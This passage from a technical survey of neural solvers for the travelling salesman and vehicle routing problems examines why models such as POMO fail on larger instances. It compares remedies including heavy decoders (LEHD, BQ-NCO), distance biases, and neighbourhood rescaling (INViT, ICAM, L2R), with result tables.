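Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each component of the embeddings and divides by a standard deviation. During training, it computes both from the current batch. The standard version also keeps running averages of them to use at test time. Suppose a component has mean 5 and standard deviation 1 in training, but mean 8 and standard deviation 2 at 200 cities. Normalising with the stored averages gives it mean 3 and standard deviation 2, whereas the next layer was trained on inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

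Joshi and colleagues found that standard batch normalisation transferred worse than no normalisation. Recomputing the statistics from the test batch worked better, as did layer normalisation, which rescales each city's embedding using only its own components. Joshi and colleagues call their fixes "temporary hacks".

Even in the best version, the average of all city embeddings, which the decoder uses to represent the whole instance, was almost identical for different instances at larger sizes. Averaging alone would produce this effect when cities are placed uniformly at random. For example, the mean horizontal coordinate of n such cities in the unit square has a standard deviation of 0.289/√n, which is 0.041 at 50 cities and 0.020 at 200.

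Later tests at larger sizes complicate the advice on normalisation. In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained three versions of a network on 100-city instances. The network has a heavy decoder, which recomputes the embeddings at every step, and the versions differ only in normalisation. Instance normalisation computes its statistics from the cities in each instance separately.

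| Normalisation | 100 cities | 200 cities | 500 cities | 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58% | 0.86% | 1.56% | 3.17% |
| Batch | 0.78% | 1.31% | 3.81% | 12.21% |
| Instance | 0.64% | 1.20% | 34.39% | 222.73% |

Instance normalisation stores no statistics from training, yet its performance collapsed, so computing statistics afresh for each instance does not always solve the problem. At 200 cities, the largest size Joshi and colleagues tested, it still looked slightly better than batch normalisation. But 200 cities is only twice the training size here, whereas their tests went up to four times the training size. When Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison on POMO, which has a light decoder, the gap at 1,000 cities was between 41% and 46% for every option. The effect of normalisation evidently depends on the rest of the network. *MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026)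 has since improved POMO's results on unfamiliar layouts by mixing several kinds of normalisation.

### Step by step or all at once

Researchers call the attention model's step-by-step decoding autoregressive. A non-autoregressive, or one-shot, network instead computes a probability for every edge at once, using the embeddings of the edge's two cities and the average city embedding. A simple procedure then starts at a random city and repeatedly follows the most probable edge to an unvisited city.

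One-shot prediction is much faster, but it treats the edges as independent. Suppose an instance has two tours of almost equal length that differ in one region. A one-shot network may give the edges of both a probability near one half, and the walk can then enter the region along one tour and leave along the other, skipping some cities. A step-by-step decoder can adjust its probabilities after the first choice.

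Joshi and colleagues found that step-by-step decoders fitted the training data better than one-shot networks and transferred significantly better to larger instances, even when the encoder had no information about each city's neighbours. One-shot networks gained more from extra parameters, and earlier ones had used over 30 layers and 10 million parameters to compete. Joshi and colleagues suspect that networks of that size memorise the patterns of small instances, but they tested one-shot networks only up to about 1.5 million parameters.

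The amount of search that follows the network matters at least as much. François, Cappart and Rousseau (2019), in *How to Evaluate Machine Learning Approaches for Combinatorial Optimization*, found that without search, the attention model was the best of the learned methods they compared, but that a one-shot network overtook it once both used search. *Streamlining the Design Space of ML4TSP Suggests Principles for Learning and Search*, a later study that recombined learned and search components from many solvers, reports an overall advantage for one-shot and supervised methods. Yi and colleagues, however, describe one-shot solvers as typically producing worse solutions. The result of Joshi and colleagues is best read as applying to networks followed by little search.

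### Supervised or reinforcement learning

The networks trained by reinforcement learning did better than the supervised ones with greedy decoding, both at the training sizes and at larger sizes, but the supervised networks did better with beam search or sampling.

Joshi and colleagues trace this to differences in the networks' confidence. A supervised network learns each step from the optimal partial tour, so it is never trained to continue from its own mistakes, and its probabilities stay spread out. Reinforcement learning with a greedy rollout as the baseline rewards a good single tour and produces very confident choices. If a network gives its most likely city a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps, more than a third of all samples are the same tour, and drawing more samples adds little. At 0.9 per step, the most likely tour comes up about three times in 100,000 samples, so a search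 has many different tours to compare.

A year earlier, Chaitanya Joshi, Thomas Laurent and Xavier Bresson had compared the two methods in *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem*. They used the full attention model, 100 million training examples and a beam search that kept 1,280 tours. The methods' ranking by optimality gap changed as the test problems moved further from the training size.

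| Training size → test size | Decoding | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 → 100 | greedy | 10.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 → 100 | beam search | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| 50 → 100 | greedy | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| 50 → 100 | beam search | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 20 → 100 | greedy | 32.3% | 15.2% |
| 20 → 100 | beam search | 27.9% | 18.0% |

Supervised learning with beam search did better than reinforcement learning at the training size and at twice that size, but worse at five times that size. On instances of 150 to 500 cities, reinforcement learning did better under every kind of decoding, though no network came close to optimal.

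The heavy decoder reversed this ranking. Luo and colleagues trained their network on 50-city instances with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. At 200 cities the supervised version had a gap of 1.5% and the reinforcement-learning version 12.6%. Reinforcement learning has to build complete tours before it can score them, and the heavy decoder repeats all its layers at every step of a tour, so training needed too much computation to converge in a reasonable time. Supervised learning alone does not explain the good transfer, because POMO still did poorly on large instances when Luo and colleagues trained it on optimal tours.

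## From 100 to 1,000 cities: the collapse of POMO and the heavy-decoder repair

Yeong-Dae Kwon and colleagues introduced POMO (policy optimization with multiple optima) in 2020. It is excellent at the problem size it was trained on but fails on much larger problems. POMO keeps the light decoder of Kool and colleagues' attention model, but it has six attention layers in the encoder instead of three and uses a different training method.

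### Many starting cities and a shared baseline

A closed tour can start at any city. The sequences A–B–C–D, B–C–D–A, C–D–A–B and D–A–B–C all describe the same 14 km tour of the rectangle. The attention model has to learn where to begin, whereas POMO builds one tour starting from each city. A 100-city instance therefore gives 100 tours, any of which could be optimal.

POMO also uses these tours as the baseline for REINFORCE. It subtracts the mean length of all tours sampled for an instance from the length of each, so it needs no frozen copy of the network. Suppose the four tours of the rectangle are 14, 14, 16 and 14 km long. Their mean is 14.5 km, the differences are −0.5, −0.5, +1.5 and −0.5, and the update makes the 16 km tour less probable and the 14 km tours more probable. If the baseline were a frozen copy's 14 km tour, the three 14 km tours would have no effect on the update.

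The mean includes the tour being compared with it, so this baseline depends on the sampled tour and the gradient estimate is biased. The bias is harmless because it changes the average estimate's size but not its direction. Each tour contributes 1/N of the mean of N tours, which multiplies the average estimate by 1 − 1/N. With 100 tours, the average estimate shrinks by 1%.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Light Decoder-Based Solvers for Vehicle Routing Problems* that so many tours fit into memory because they all share one set of embeddings, which the encoder computes once.

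At test time POMO builds a greedy tour from every city and keeps the shortest. It usually adds eightfold augmentation, which repeats this on the eight versions of the map produced by quarter turns and reflections of the unit square. A city at (0.2, 0.7), for example, appears at (0.7, 0.2) in one version and at (0.8, 0.7) in another. The optimal tour stays the same, but a network that takes raw coordinates treats the eight versions as different inputs and often produces different tours. With augmentation, POMO picks the shortest of 800 tours for a 100-city problem.

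### How far the gap grows

Luo and colleagues ran POMO's published code, with networks trained at 100 nodes, on larger uniform instances. On the TSP the gap was 0.13% at 100 cities, 1.5% at 200, 22% at 500 and 41% at 1,000. The 41% is for the best of 8,000 tours, yet it is worse than nearest neighbour's 25% and the 34.8% that Askari and colleagues measured for a single greedy tour from the plain attention model. The networks and test instances differ, but POMO's large advantage at 100 cities evidently did not carry over to 1,000.

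Simulation-guided beam search, which completes trial tours to decide which partial tours to keep, reduced POMO's gap at 1,000 cities to 26%. This was still larger than nearest neighbour's gap, and the search took 7.4 hours for 128 instances.

On the CVRP the gap was 0.7% at 100 customers, 4.9% at 200, 20% at 500 and 129% at 1,000, where POMO's plans were more than twice as long as LKH-3's. Vehicle capacity also grows with the size of the test instances, from 50 at 100 customers to 80 at 200, 100 at 500 and 250 at 1,000. With a mean demand of 5, a full vehicle serves about 10, 16, 20 and 50 customers respectively. The largest instances therefore have ten times as many customers as those in training, and about five times as many customers per route.

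When Huang and colleagues retrained POMO on the CVRP, its gap at 1,000 customers was 110.6%, but only 33.3% without the normalisation layers. On the TSP, removing these layers had left POMO's gap above 40%. The 129% gap is therefore a poor measure of the light decoder's effect alone.

### Embeddings computed only once

Luo and colleagues attribute the failure to how the network divides work between its encoder and decoder. They argue that the encoder's fixed embeddings capture features specific to the training size and represent the relations among cities less well as the number of cities grows.

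More exactly, Huang and colleagues argue that the best way to finish a tour depends only on the current city, the first city and the set of unvisited cities. But the encoder's attention mixes information about all cities into every embedding, so the embedding of an unvisited city still contains information about visited cities that no longer matter. They compare this with language models, which store the key and value vectors of earlier words to avoid recomputing them. Those vectors stay relevant because the context only grows, whereas in routing the set of relevant cities shrinks at every step.

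The encoder's output must also work for every remaining problem that could arise. Halfway through a tour, there are about 10²⁹ possible sets of unvisited cities if the tour has 100 cities, and about 10²⁹⁹ if it has 1,000.

To test how much the irrelevant information matters, Huang and colleagues doubled the number of customers in CVRP instances by adding random ones. The encoder processed all the customers, but the decoder received only the embeddings of the original ones, which imitates the middle of a construction. POMO's gap rose from 1.0% to 1.9% at 100 customers and fell slightly, from 11.1% to 10.3%, at 500. The effect of irrelevant customers on the embeddings is therefore far too small to explain POMO's collapse.

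They conclude that static embeddings contain useful information which the decoder is too simple to exploit. As evidence, they modified the version of POMO without normalisation, which had a gap of 33.3% at 1,000 customers. Adding two encoder layers reduced the gap to 30.2%, while a modestly stronger decoder reduced it to 18.1%.

They fine-tuned POMO on larger instances, updating only the decoder, only the encoder, or both, and the gaps at 1,000 customers were 15.2%, 9.6% and 11.7% respectively. They take the weak decoder-only result as a sign that the decoder's design is flawed. The result fits equally well with a fault in the embeddings, since fine-tuning only the encoder left a smaller gap.

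### Softmax dilution

The decoder's final softmax becomes less concentrated as the number of candidates grows, just as attention weights do. Suppose the best city scores 6 higher than every other. Since e⁶ is about 403, its probability is 403/(403 + 99), or 0.80, among 100 candidates, and 403/(403 + 999), or 0.29, among 1,000. Keeping it at 0.80 among 1,000 would take a lead of 8.3. POMO's scores lie between −10 and 10, so a lead of that size is possible, but training on 100 cities does not require one.

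Fewer candidates remain at each step, so dilution is worst at the start of the tour. With a constant lead of 6, sampling picks a city other than the top-scoring one in about 11 steps of a 100-city tour and about 500 steps of a 1,000-city tour.

The measurements of Luo and colleagues follow this pattern. They compared POMO's greedy tours with 100 rounds of random sampling, both with eightfold augmentation:

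| Cities | Greedy | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| 200 | 1.46% | 1.61% |
| 500 | 21.9% | 37.3% |
| 1,000 | 40.6% | 82.0% |

Sampling helps at the training size but doubles the gap at 1,000 cities, where it took 117 hours for 1,000 instances instead of about one hour. Dilution predicts this result, but the evidence is indirect because the paper does not report the probabilities.

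Greedy decoding takes the top-scoring city however small its probability, so dilution of the final probabilities cannot explain the greedy column, but dilution in the attention layers does affect greedy tours. In a light decoder, the query that represents the current situation is a weighted average of vectors from the unvisited cities, and the tour's current city influences only the weights. If the weights spread over 1,000 cities, the average holds little information about the current city.

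Huang and colleagues added the embedding of the last city to the query, so that its position no longer has to pass through the attention weights. This one change, which they call identity mapping, reduced the retrained POMO's gap at 1,000 customers from 110.6% to 23.5%.

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers*, corrected the attention weights themselves, in networks that recompute their embeddings at every step. They multiplied the attention scores by log n / log 100, where n is the size of the test instance. At 1,000 cities the factor is 1.5, which would turn the lead of 6 in the illustration above into 9 and the probability of 0.29 into 0.89. Without further training, the correction reduced their smallest network's gap at 1,000 cities from 4.05% to 2.17%. They did not apply it to POMO, so how much of POMO's greedy gap comes from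 dilution remains open.

### LEHD: one encoder layer, six decoder layers

The remedy of Luo and colleagues moves most of the network into the decoder. Their model is called LEHD, for light encoder and heavy decoder. The encoder has a single attention layer. At every step, the decoder takes as input

[W₁ h_first ; W₂ h_last ; embeddings of all unvisited cities],

where the learned matrices W₁ and W₂ mark the city to which the tour must return and the city where it now stands. Six attention layers update all these vectors together. A final linear map turns each unvisited city's vector into a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Visited cities do not enter the calculation at all.

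If a tour of the rectangle starts at A and moves to B, the decoder receives A and B as the marked cities and C and D as candidates. After the tour moves to C, the decoder starts again from A, C and D, and B no longer affects its choices.

For the CVRP, the network adds the remaining capacity to the two marked embeddings. It gives each customer two scores, one for driving there directly and one for passing through the depot first.

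LEHD learns by imitating stretches of solutions to one million instances of 100 nodes, solved by Concorde for the TSP and by HGS for the CVRP. Any stretch of an optimal tour is the shortest path between its two ends through the cities in between, because a shorter path would also shorten the whole tour. If the optimal tour is 1–2–3–4–5–6–7–8–9, one training example is the stretch 6–5–4–3–2. The path starts at 6 and must end at 2, and the network chooses the next city from 3, 4 and 5. The correct choice is 5, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to 5. The path then continues from 5, and the network chooses between 3 and 4.

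Each round of training uses one stretch of every solved tour, with a random length from 4 to 100 cities and a random direction. One 100-city tour contains 100 × 97 × 2 = 19,400 such stretches, so a small set of labelled tours provides many training examples. Luo and colleagues expect training on subproblems of many sizes to favour rules that do not depend on size. However, none of these subproblems has more than 100 cities, while about the first 900 steps of constructing a 1,000-city tour involve larger ones.

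LEHD's gap was 3.2% at 1,000 cities with a single greedy tour. POMO failed with the same supervised training, so the labels alone do not explain this result.

LEHD's main drawback is still its need for labels, because strong solutions are scarce for less-studied problems. Luo and colleagues partly address this by training the network briefly with reinforcement learning, using it to solve 200,000 instances with a procedure that repeatedly rebuilds random stretches of a tour, and then training it to imitate its own solutions. After 2.7 days of training without an outside solver, the greedy gap at 1,000 cities was 4.5%, compared with 3.1% on the same test set for the version trained on Concorde's solutions.

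LEHD also depends on receiving only the relevant nodes. When Huang and colleagues added an equal number of random customers to LEHD's input at every step and removed them only before the last decoder layer, its gap at 100 customers rose from 3.6% to 13.0%. A comparable disturbance had barely affected POMO.

### BQ-NCO: the remaining problem as the state

Darko Drakulic and colleagues reached a similar design at about the same time by asking what information a solver needs halfway through a tour. Their method, BQ-NCO, uses bisimulation quotienting (BQ), which merges states that have the same future.

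The partial tours A–B–C–D and A–C–B–D leave the same task, which is to get from D back to A through all the unvisited cities. BQ-NCO therefore treats them as one state, rather than keeping the order of the visited cities. With ten cities between the first and the current one, 3,628,800 orders reduce to a single state. The exact Held–Karp algorithm uses the same observation.

At each step, the network therefore receives only the remaining subproblem, as if it were a new instance, and recomputes everything from it. It has no separate encoder. Luo and colleagues compared all three models on uniform instances. POMO's figures are for the best of its many augmented tours, while the other two models built one greedy tour per instance.

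| Problem and model | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, POMO | 0.13% | 1.5% | 22.2% | 40.6% |
| TSP, BQ-NCO | 0.58% | 0.90% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| TSP, LEHD | 0.58% | 0.86% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| CVRP, POMO | 0.69% | 4.9% | 19.9% | 128.9% |
| CVRP, BQ-NCO | 3.0% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| CVRP, LEHD | 3.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.9% |

At the training size, POMO is clearly ahead because it is fast enough to build hundreds of tours. From 500 nodes up, the heavy decoders do much better on both problems.

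The table does not settle whether LEHD or BQ-NCO is better, because Luo and colleagues trained the BQ-NCO networks themselves. Huang and colleagues used the released BQ-NCO model and measured a gap of 5.9% at 1,000 customers instead of 9.8%. Luo, Luo and colleagues list BQ-NCO at 2.3% on the TSP with 1,000 cities, a better result than LEHD's.

### The cost of re-embedding

An attention layer with m nodes makes m² comparisons. LEHD runs six layers at each of n steps, on a set of nodes that shrinks by one each time. The total is 6 × (n² + (n−1)² + … + 1), or about 2n³. A light-decoder model makes 6n² comparisons in its six encoder layers and roughly n² more to build one tour. For a single tour, LEHD therefore makes about 30 times as many comparisons at 100 cities and about 300 times as many at 1,000.

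Luo and colleagues report that LEHD took 1.6 minutes on 128 instances of 1,000 cities, while POMO took 8 minutes. POMO took longer because it built thousands of tours per instance, although it built each one more than a thousand times faster than LEHD did. At 1,000 cities, building one careful tour with a heavy decoder is a better use of computation than building thousands with a light one.

Memory during training is the tighter limit. The following rough estimates count only the attention weights, at four bytes each and eight heads per layer. Reinforcement learning stores all steps of a tour, so a six-layer heavy decoder needs about 64 megabytes per 100-city tour and 6.4 gigabytes for POMO's 100 tours of one instance. The light decoder needs about 16 megabytes for the same 100 tours. Imitation learning avoids the problem because every choice has a correct answer, so the network can learn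 from one step at a time. This takes at most about 2 megabytes per instance, and a batch of 1,024 instances fits easily on the 24-gigabyte graphics card that Luo and colleagues used.

### ReLD: improving the light decoder

Huang and colleagues tried to keep decoding computationally light and training label-free. Their model, ReLD, makes two changes to POMO's decoder. Identity mapping adds the last city's embedding and the remaining capacity directly to the query, and a small two-layer network then transforms the result. Both operations run once per step regardless of the number of nodes, so decoding computation grows with instance size as before.

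ReLD also adds a term for distance. The score of city i becomes

u_i = 10 · tanh(q · h_i / √128 − log(dist_i)),

where dist_i is the distance from the current city. A city 0.05 away gets a bonus of 3.0 inside the tanh and a city 0.5 away one of 0.7, so the network no longer has to work out from the embeddings alone which cities are near. ReLD drops the normalisation layers too, and it trains on 40 to 100 customers with varying vehicle capacities instead of a fixed size and capacity.

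ReLD's gap was 0.96% at 100 customers, 1.7% at 200, 3.0% at 500 and 6.8% at 1,000. Its gap was smaller than LEHD's up to 500 customers but larger at 1,000, where LEHD's was 4.9%. ReLD took 0.9 minutes to solve the 128 largest instances, building many tours for each, while LEHD took 1.3 minutes building only one.

The decoder changes account for less of this improvement than the paper's title suggests. The gaps at 1,000 customers for partial versions were:

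| Version | Gap at 1,000 customers |
|---|---|
| POMO, retrained | 110.6% |
| POMO without normalisation | 33.3% |
| The same, with the new decoder | 18.1% |
| ReLD without the new decoder | 9.6% |
| ReLD | 6.8% |

Adding the distance term and the more varied training to POMO without normalisation reduced the gap to 9.6%, while the new decoder alone reduced it to 18.1%. Extra parameters do not help by themselves either. When Huang and colleagues replaced the linear maps that produce the queries and keys with small networks, the gap at 1,000 customers rose to 169%.

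The light decoder can also be trained on larger instances. A ReLD model trained mostly on 100 to 500 customers produced plans averaging 172.8 in length at 7,000 customers, compared with 172.1 for HGS. HGS is a weak baseline at that size, but at 5,000 customers ReLD produced shorter plans than LEHD and BQ-NCO, averaging 128.8 against 138.2 and 139.8.

Huang and colleagues also describe, but have not tested, a compromise in which a network would recompute its embeddings every K steps instead of at every step or never. Recomputing them every ten steps would cut the computation for re-embedding roughly tenfold, and each set would need to work for only ten choices.

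### Deeper decoders

Most heavy decoders have between one and three million parameters. To test the effect of scale, Luo, Luo and colleagues trained twelve TSP networks, one for each combination of depth (6, 12, 24 or 42 layers) and embedding width (128, 256 or 512). The networks have no encoder beyond a linear projection, and the largest has 144 million parameters. Each was trained in a single pass over 60 million solved 100-city instances.

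Depth helped much more than width. At the training size, doubling the parameters by adding layers roughly halved the gap, while doubling them by widening the embeddings reduced it by only 15% to 24%. The advantage held at 1,000 cities, where three networks with 1.3 million parameters each had gaps of 2.2% with 6 layers of width 128, 1.3% with 24 layers of width 64, and 0.99% with 96 layers of width 32. Replacing LEHD's 6 decoder layers with 24 narrower ones cut its gap from 3.2% to 1.8%, with slightly fewer parameters in total.

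One reason may be that deep networks are less biased toward the nearest cities. When the optimal next city was not among the eight closest to the current one, the 6-layer network of width 128 still chose correctly about 83% of the time, the widest 6-layer network about 87%, and the 42-layer network of width 128 more than 93%.

The table gives the greedy gaps at 1,000 cities for four layouts. In the explosion layout, cities near a random centre move outwards and leave a hole. In the implosion layout, they move inwards. All networks trained only on uniform instances.

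| Layers × width | Uniform | Explosion | Implosion | Clustered | Time, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 128 | 2.2% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 6.6% | 1.6 min |
| 42 × 128 | 0.87% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 11 min |
| 42 × 256 | 0.74% | 0.96% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 21 min |
| 42 × 512 | 0.58% | 0.67% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 28 min |

The widest 42-layer network stays below 1.3% on every layout, and the second widest does so on every layout except the clustered one. Every network in the table does worst on the clustered layout. The times are for 128 instances, and networks with seven times as many layers took about seven times as long. These results are for the TSP, and Luo, Luo and colleagues leave the CVRP to future work.

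### Training the network to look ahead

LEHD learns to choose one city at a time, which may encourage the kind of short-sighted choices that the tests of Askari and colleagues suggested in the attention model. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Foresight*, address this with extra training targets. While LEHD learns to predict the next city, four small additional modules learn to predict the four cities after it. Module k receives the output of the module before it and the embedding of the correct previous city, so each prediction starts from the right place. The training loss is

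L = L_main + γ · (mean loss of the four modules),

with γ = 0.2 for the TSP and 0.1 for the CVRP. After training, they discard the modules, so building a tour takes exactly as long as before. Language-model developers use a similar technique, multi-token prediction, and the design follows the one in the model DeepSeek-V3.

With lookahead, the greedy gap fell from 3.56% to 2.85% at 1,000 cities and from 7.5% to 6.2% at 1,000 customers. At 100 cities the two networks had almost equal gaps, 0.56% and 0.53%. Each training epoch took about 40% longer with lookahead, but the network that used it overtook the original at 1,000 cities after fewer than 50 of the 150 epochs.

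These comparisons use an LEHD that Jiang and colleagues retrained, which was weaker than the original. LEHD's published gaps are 3.2% at 1,000 cities and 4.9% at 1,000 customers. Compared with those figures, the gain on the TSP shrinks to about 0.3 percentage points, and the lookahead version is worse on the CVRP. Results on library instances are also mixed.

It is also unclear how lookahead helps. The extra modules share only the one-layer encoder with the main network, so their training signal reaches the city embeddings but not the six decoder layers that choose the next city. When Jiang and colleagues attached the modules to the decoder instead, the gap at 1,000 cities was 3.44%, barely better than without them. They suggest that the decoder's vectors already contain the context of the current step, which acts as noise when the modules predict later steps. The gain therefore seems to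 come from better city embeddings. The experiments do not test whether the decoder itself plans further ahead.

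## Making a large problem look like a small one

Heavy decoders fixed the collapse at 1,000 cities, but not at much larger sizes. In *Learning to Reduce Search Space for Generalizable Neural Routing Solver*, Zhou, Wang and Lin (2025) tested LEHD, a heavy-decoder model trained on 100 cities, on larger uniform maps. Its greedy gap grew from about 3% at 1,000 cities to 15.5% at 5,000 and 27.2% at 10,000, worse than nearest neighbour. At 50,000 cities it ran out of memory.

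Other researchers change the input to the network so that each decision on a large map resembles one from training. They limit the choice to nearby cities, enlarge the part of the map around the current city, or cut the problem into small pieces.

### What stays the same around a city

A 10,000-city map has a hundred times as many cities as a training map, but the next city on a good tour is still almost always one of the few nearby. In *INViT*, Fang, Song and colleagues (2024) solved random TSP and CVRP instances of several sizes and ranked each optimal next stop by its distance from the current one. More than 98% of the optimal next stops were among the eight nearest neighbours. Apart from their scale, those neighbours form the same kind of random pattern at every map size.

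Cities outside the neighbourhood could still influence the right choice. To test this, Fang and colleagues added random cities outside the unit square, solved the enlarged instances and counted how many of the original optimal edges remained. The effect was fairly small for the TSP but larger for the CVRP, where extra customers can change which customers share a vehicle.

They blame the failure of ordinary attention models partly on the dilution of attention by distant cities and partly on crowding, which they call embedding aliasing. For a trained encoder h there is a constant L such that

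‖h(a) − h(b)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − b‖

for any two cities a and b, so cities that lie very close together get nearly identical embeddings. The two closest of n random cities are on average about 0.7/n apart, which is 0.007 at 100 cities and 0.00007 at 10,000. At some size the decoder can no longer tell such cities apart. The closest pair exaggerates the problem, because a good tour usually visits both cities in succession anyway. The typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks only tenfold between these sizes, but that is still far outside the training range.

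### A local policy beside the global one

*Towards Generalizable Neural Solvers for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Gao, Shang and colleagues, 2023) adds a small second network to POMO that receives only the K nearest cities the tour can still visit. The combined method is called ELG, for ensemble of local and global policies. For each neighbour, the local network receives the direction from the current city and the distance divided by that of the farthest neighbour. Distances of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05 therefore become 0.4, 0.8 and 1, as do distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 on a sparser map. For the CVRP, ELG also divides each customer's demand by the vehicle's remaining capacity.

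The score of a neighbour is

u = 10 · tanh(u_global − scaled distance + u_local).

All other cities get a local score of zero and a fixed penalty of at least 1 instead of the scaled distance. The model can still choose one of them, but only if the global network scores it much higher than the neighbours.

Gao and colleagues trained on instances of 100 uniformly distributed nodes and tested on public benchmark libraries. On TSPLIB instances of 200 to 1,002 cities, ELG had a gap of 5.9%, compared with 13.4% for POMO. On four CVRP instances based on real Belgian cities, with 3,000 to 7,000 customers, ELG's gaps ranged from 10.7% to 21.8% and POMO's from 75% to 159%.

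ELG still gets worse with size, and Zhou, Wang and Lin measured gaps of 11.3% at 1,000 uniform cities and 18.1% at 5,000. A likely reason is that its global network still takes the whole map as input. Fang and colleagues tested a version of their own network in which one of two encoders received the whole map, and its gap at 10,000 cities was 15.6%, up from 8.0%.

### Stretching a neighbourhood to the unit square

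INViT, a model by Fang and colleagues, has no global network. It takes the 50, 35 and 15 unvisited cities nearest to the current one as three nested views. A separate small encoder processes each view, and the decoder combines the results and chooses the next city from the nearest 15.

Before encoding, INViT rescales every view. If w is the larger of the view's width and height, the new coordinates are

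x′ = (x − x_min)/w and y′ = (y − y_min)/w,

so the cities fill the unit square in at least one direction. The following calculation applies this to the 50 nearest neighbours of a city away from the border. On a map of n cities, a disc of radius √(50/(πn)) contains 50 cities on average.

| | 100-city map | 10,000-city map |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the disc | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Width of the view | 0.80 | 0.080 |
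| Mean distance to nearest neighbour, before | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Stretching factor | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Mean distance to nearest neighbour, after | 0.063 | 0.063 |

After stretching, the network sees the same spacing in both maps, even though one has a hundred times as many cities. When Fang and colleagues removed the rescaling from the two-view version of INViT, its average gap over four layouts rose from 7.8% to 26.3% at 1,000 cities and from 8.0% to 66.4% at 10,000.

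The match with training is imperfect. The map's border cuts off the 50-city disc around about 96% of cities on a 100-city training map, compared with about 15% on a 10,000-city map.

Rescaling also makes it harder to represent the tour's first city, which the tour must return to and which usually lies far outside the view. INViT moves that city to the nearest point on the view's edge. Suppose the view covers x from 0.50 to 0.58 and y from 0.30 to 0.38, and the first city is at (0.1, 0.9). Its rescaled position would be (−5, 7.5), which INViT replaces with (0, 1). The network's input then shows that the first city is up and to the left but not how far away it is. This matters little in the TSP until the end of the tour, but in the CVRP the point moved to the edge is the depot, and its distance determines how much length is added by ending a route now.

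INViT was trained only on uniform maps of 100 cities. On uniform test maps its gap was 0.95% at 100 cities, 6.0% at 1,000, 6.5% at 5,000 and 6.0% at 10,000. The gaps for nearest neighbour and random insertion also hardly change beyond 1,000 cities, but they are much larger. The increase in INViT's gap between 100 and 1,000 cities may come partly from the border effect and partly from its method of building many tours and keeping the shortest, which helps less on large maps because tour lengths there vary less in proportion.

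*RsGCN* (2025) applies the same idea to a graph network that computes embeddings for all cities at once. It stretches each city's neighbourhood separately to fill as much of the unit square as possible, then computes the network's input distances.

### Weighting distance by instance size

A distance limit can also be soft. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-Conditioned Adaptation for Large-scale Generalization of Neural Routing Solver*, argue that a fixed list of neighbours can trap a solver in a poor tour. Their model, ICAM, keeps all cities available but adds a bias to the score between cities i and j:

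f = −α · log₂(n) · d(i, j),

where n is the number of cities and α is a learned positive number. ICAM uses this bias in the final scores and in every layer of the network. In those layers the weight of city j in the update of city i is proportional to exp(f + k_j), where k_j is a learned value for city j, so the layers do not compute a product for every pair of cities as ordinary attention does.

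With α = 1, log₂(n) is 6.6 at 100 cities and 10.0 at 1,000. At 100 cities, a city 0.5 away gets about a twentieth of the weight of a city 0.05 away, and at 1,000 it gets about a ninetieth. The larger map has ten times as many distant cities, but each has between four and five times less relative weight, which offsets much of the dilution. The bias does not restore the contrast between near neighbours, because their distances shrink by a factor of 3.2 while the logarithm grows by a factor of only 1.5.

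Zhou, Lin and colleagues tested the bias on POMO, which they retrained only on 100-city problems. The gap at 1,000 cities was 25.9% for plain POMO, 22.7% with distances added, 14.5% with a learned weight on the distances, and 10.8% with the factor log₂(n) as well. The log₂(n) factor adds no parameters and almost no computation.

The full ICAM model did much better, with gaps of 1.6% at 1,000 cities and 3.1% at 1,000 customers. But it trained on instances of 100 to 500 nodes, so 1,000 nodes is only twice its largest training size. INViT, whose gap was 6.0%, trained only on 100-city instances.

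### The long edge that a local view leaves out

Even if 98% of the best moves go to one of the eight nearest neighbours, a 1,000-city tour contains about 20 moves that do not, and a solver that excludes them can produce a noticeably longer tour.

Suppose a circuit board has two rows of five holes. Holes A to E lie 1 cm apart along the bottom, and F to J lie directly above them, 5 cm higher. The shortest tour runs around the edge and is 18 cm long. A solver that may only move to one of the two nearest unvisited holes starts at C, in the middle of the bottom row, and moves right to D and E. From E the shortest tour goes up to J, 5 cm away, but the two nearest unvisited holes are B, at 3 cm, and A, at 4 cm, so the solver has to turn back. It visits B and A, crosses to F, follows the top row to J and returns to C. This tour is 20.4 cm long, 13% longer than the shortest.

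A list of three neighbours would have included J. Starting at A would also have avoided the mistake, because the solver would then have finished the bottom row before it reached E. But on a large board with many rows, no starting hole avoids every mistake of this kind, and longer rows need longer lists.

Zhou, Wang and Lin measured the damage by restricting LKH-3 to edges between each city and its k nearest neighbours on 13 TSPLIB instances of 1,000 to 13,509 cities. LKH-3's average gap was 0.01% without the restriction, 15.6% with 20 neighbours and 26.9% with 10. The gap ranged from 3.1% on one instance with 10 neighbours to 64.7% on fl1400, a drilling problem. Short lists can still work well. LKH in its standard settings considers only five candidate neighbours per city, but it picks them with the help of minimum spanning trees, which can include a long edge between two groups of cities.

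Zhou, Wang and Lin also retrained LEHD with a limit on neighbours per step. Its gap at 1,000 uniform cities rose from 3.2% to 11.1% with 20 neighbours and to 7.4% with 50. On uniform maps, the edges excluded by these limits are unlikely to explain the whole increase. The retrained networks used LEHD's original settings, so their neighbourhoods were probably not rescaled and shrank as the number of cities grew.

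### Learning which cities to keep

The answer of Zhou, Wang and Lin is to let a network draw up the list. Their solver, L2R (learning to reduce), works in three stages:

1. Before construction starts, it removes the edges from each city to the farthest 10% of the others.
2. At every step, a network with a single attention layer scores all remaining candidates, using ICAM's distance bias together with learned features such as the remaining vehicle load. L2R keeps the 20 best for the TSP and the 50 best for the CVRP.
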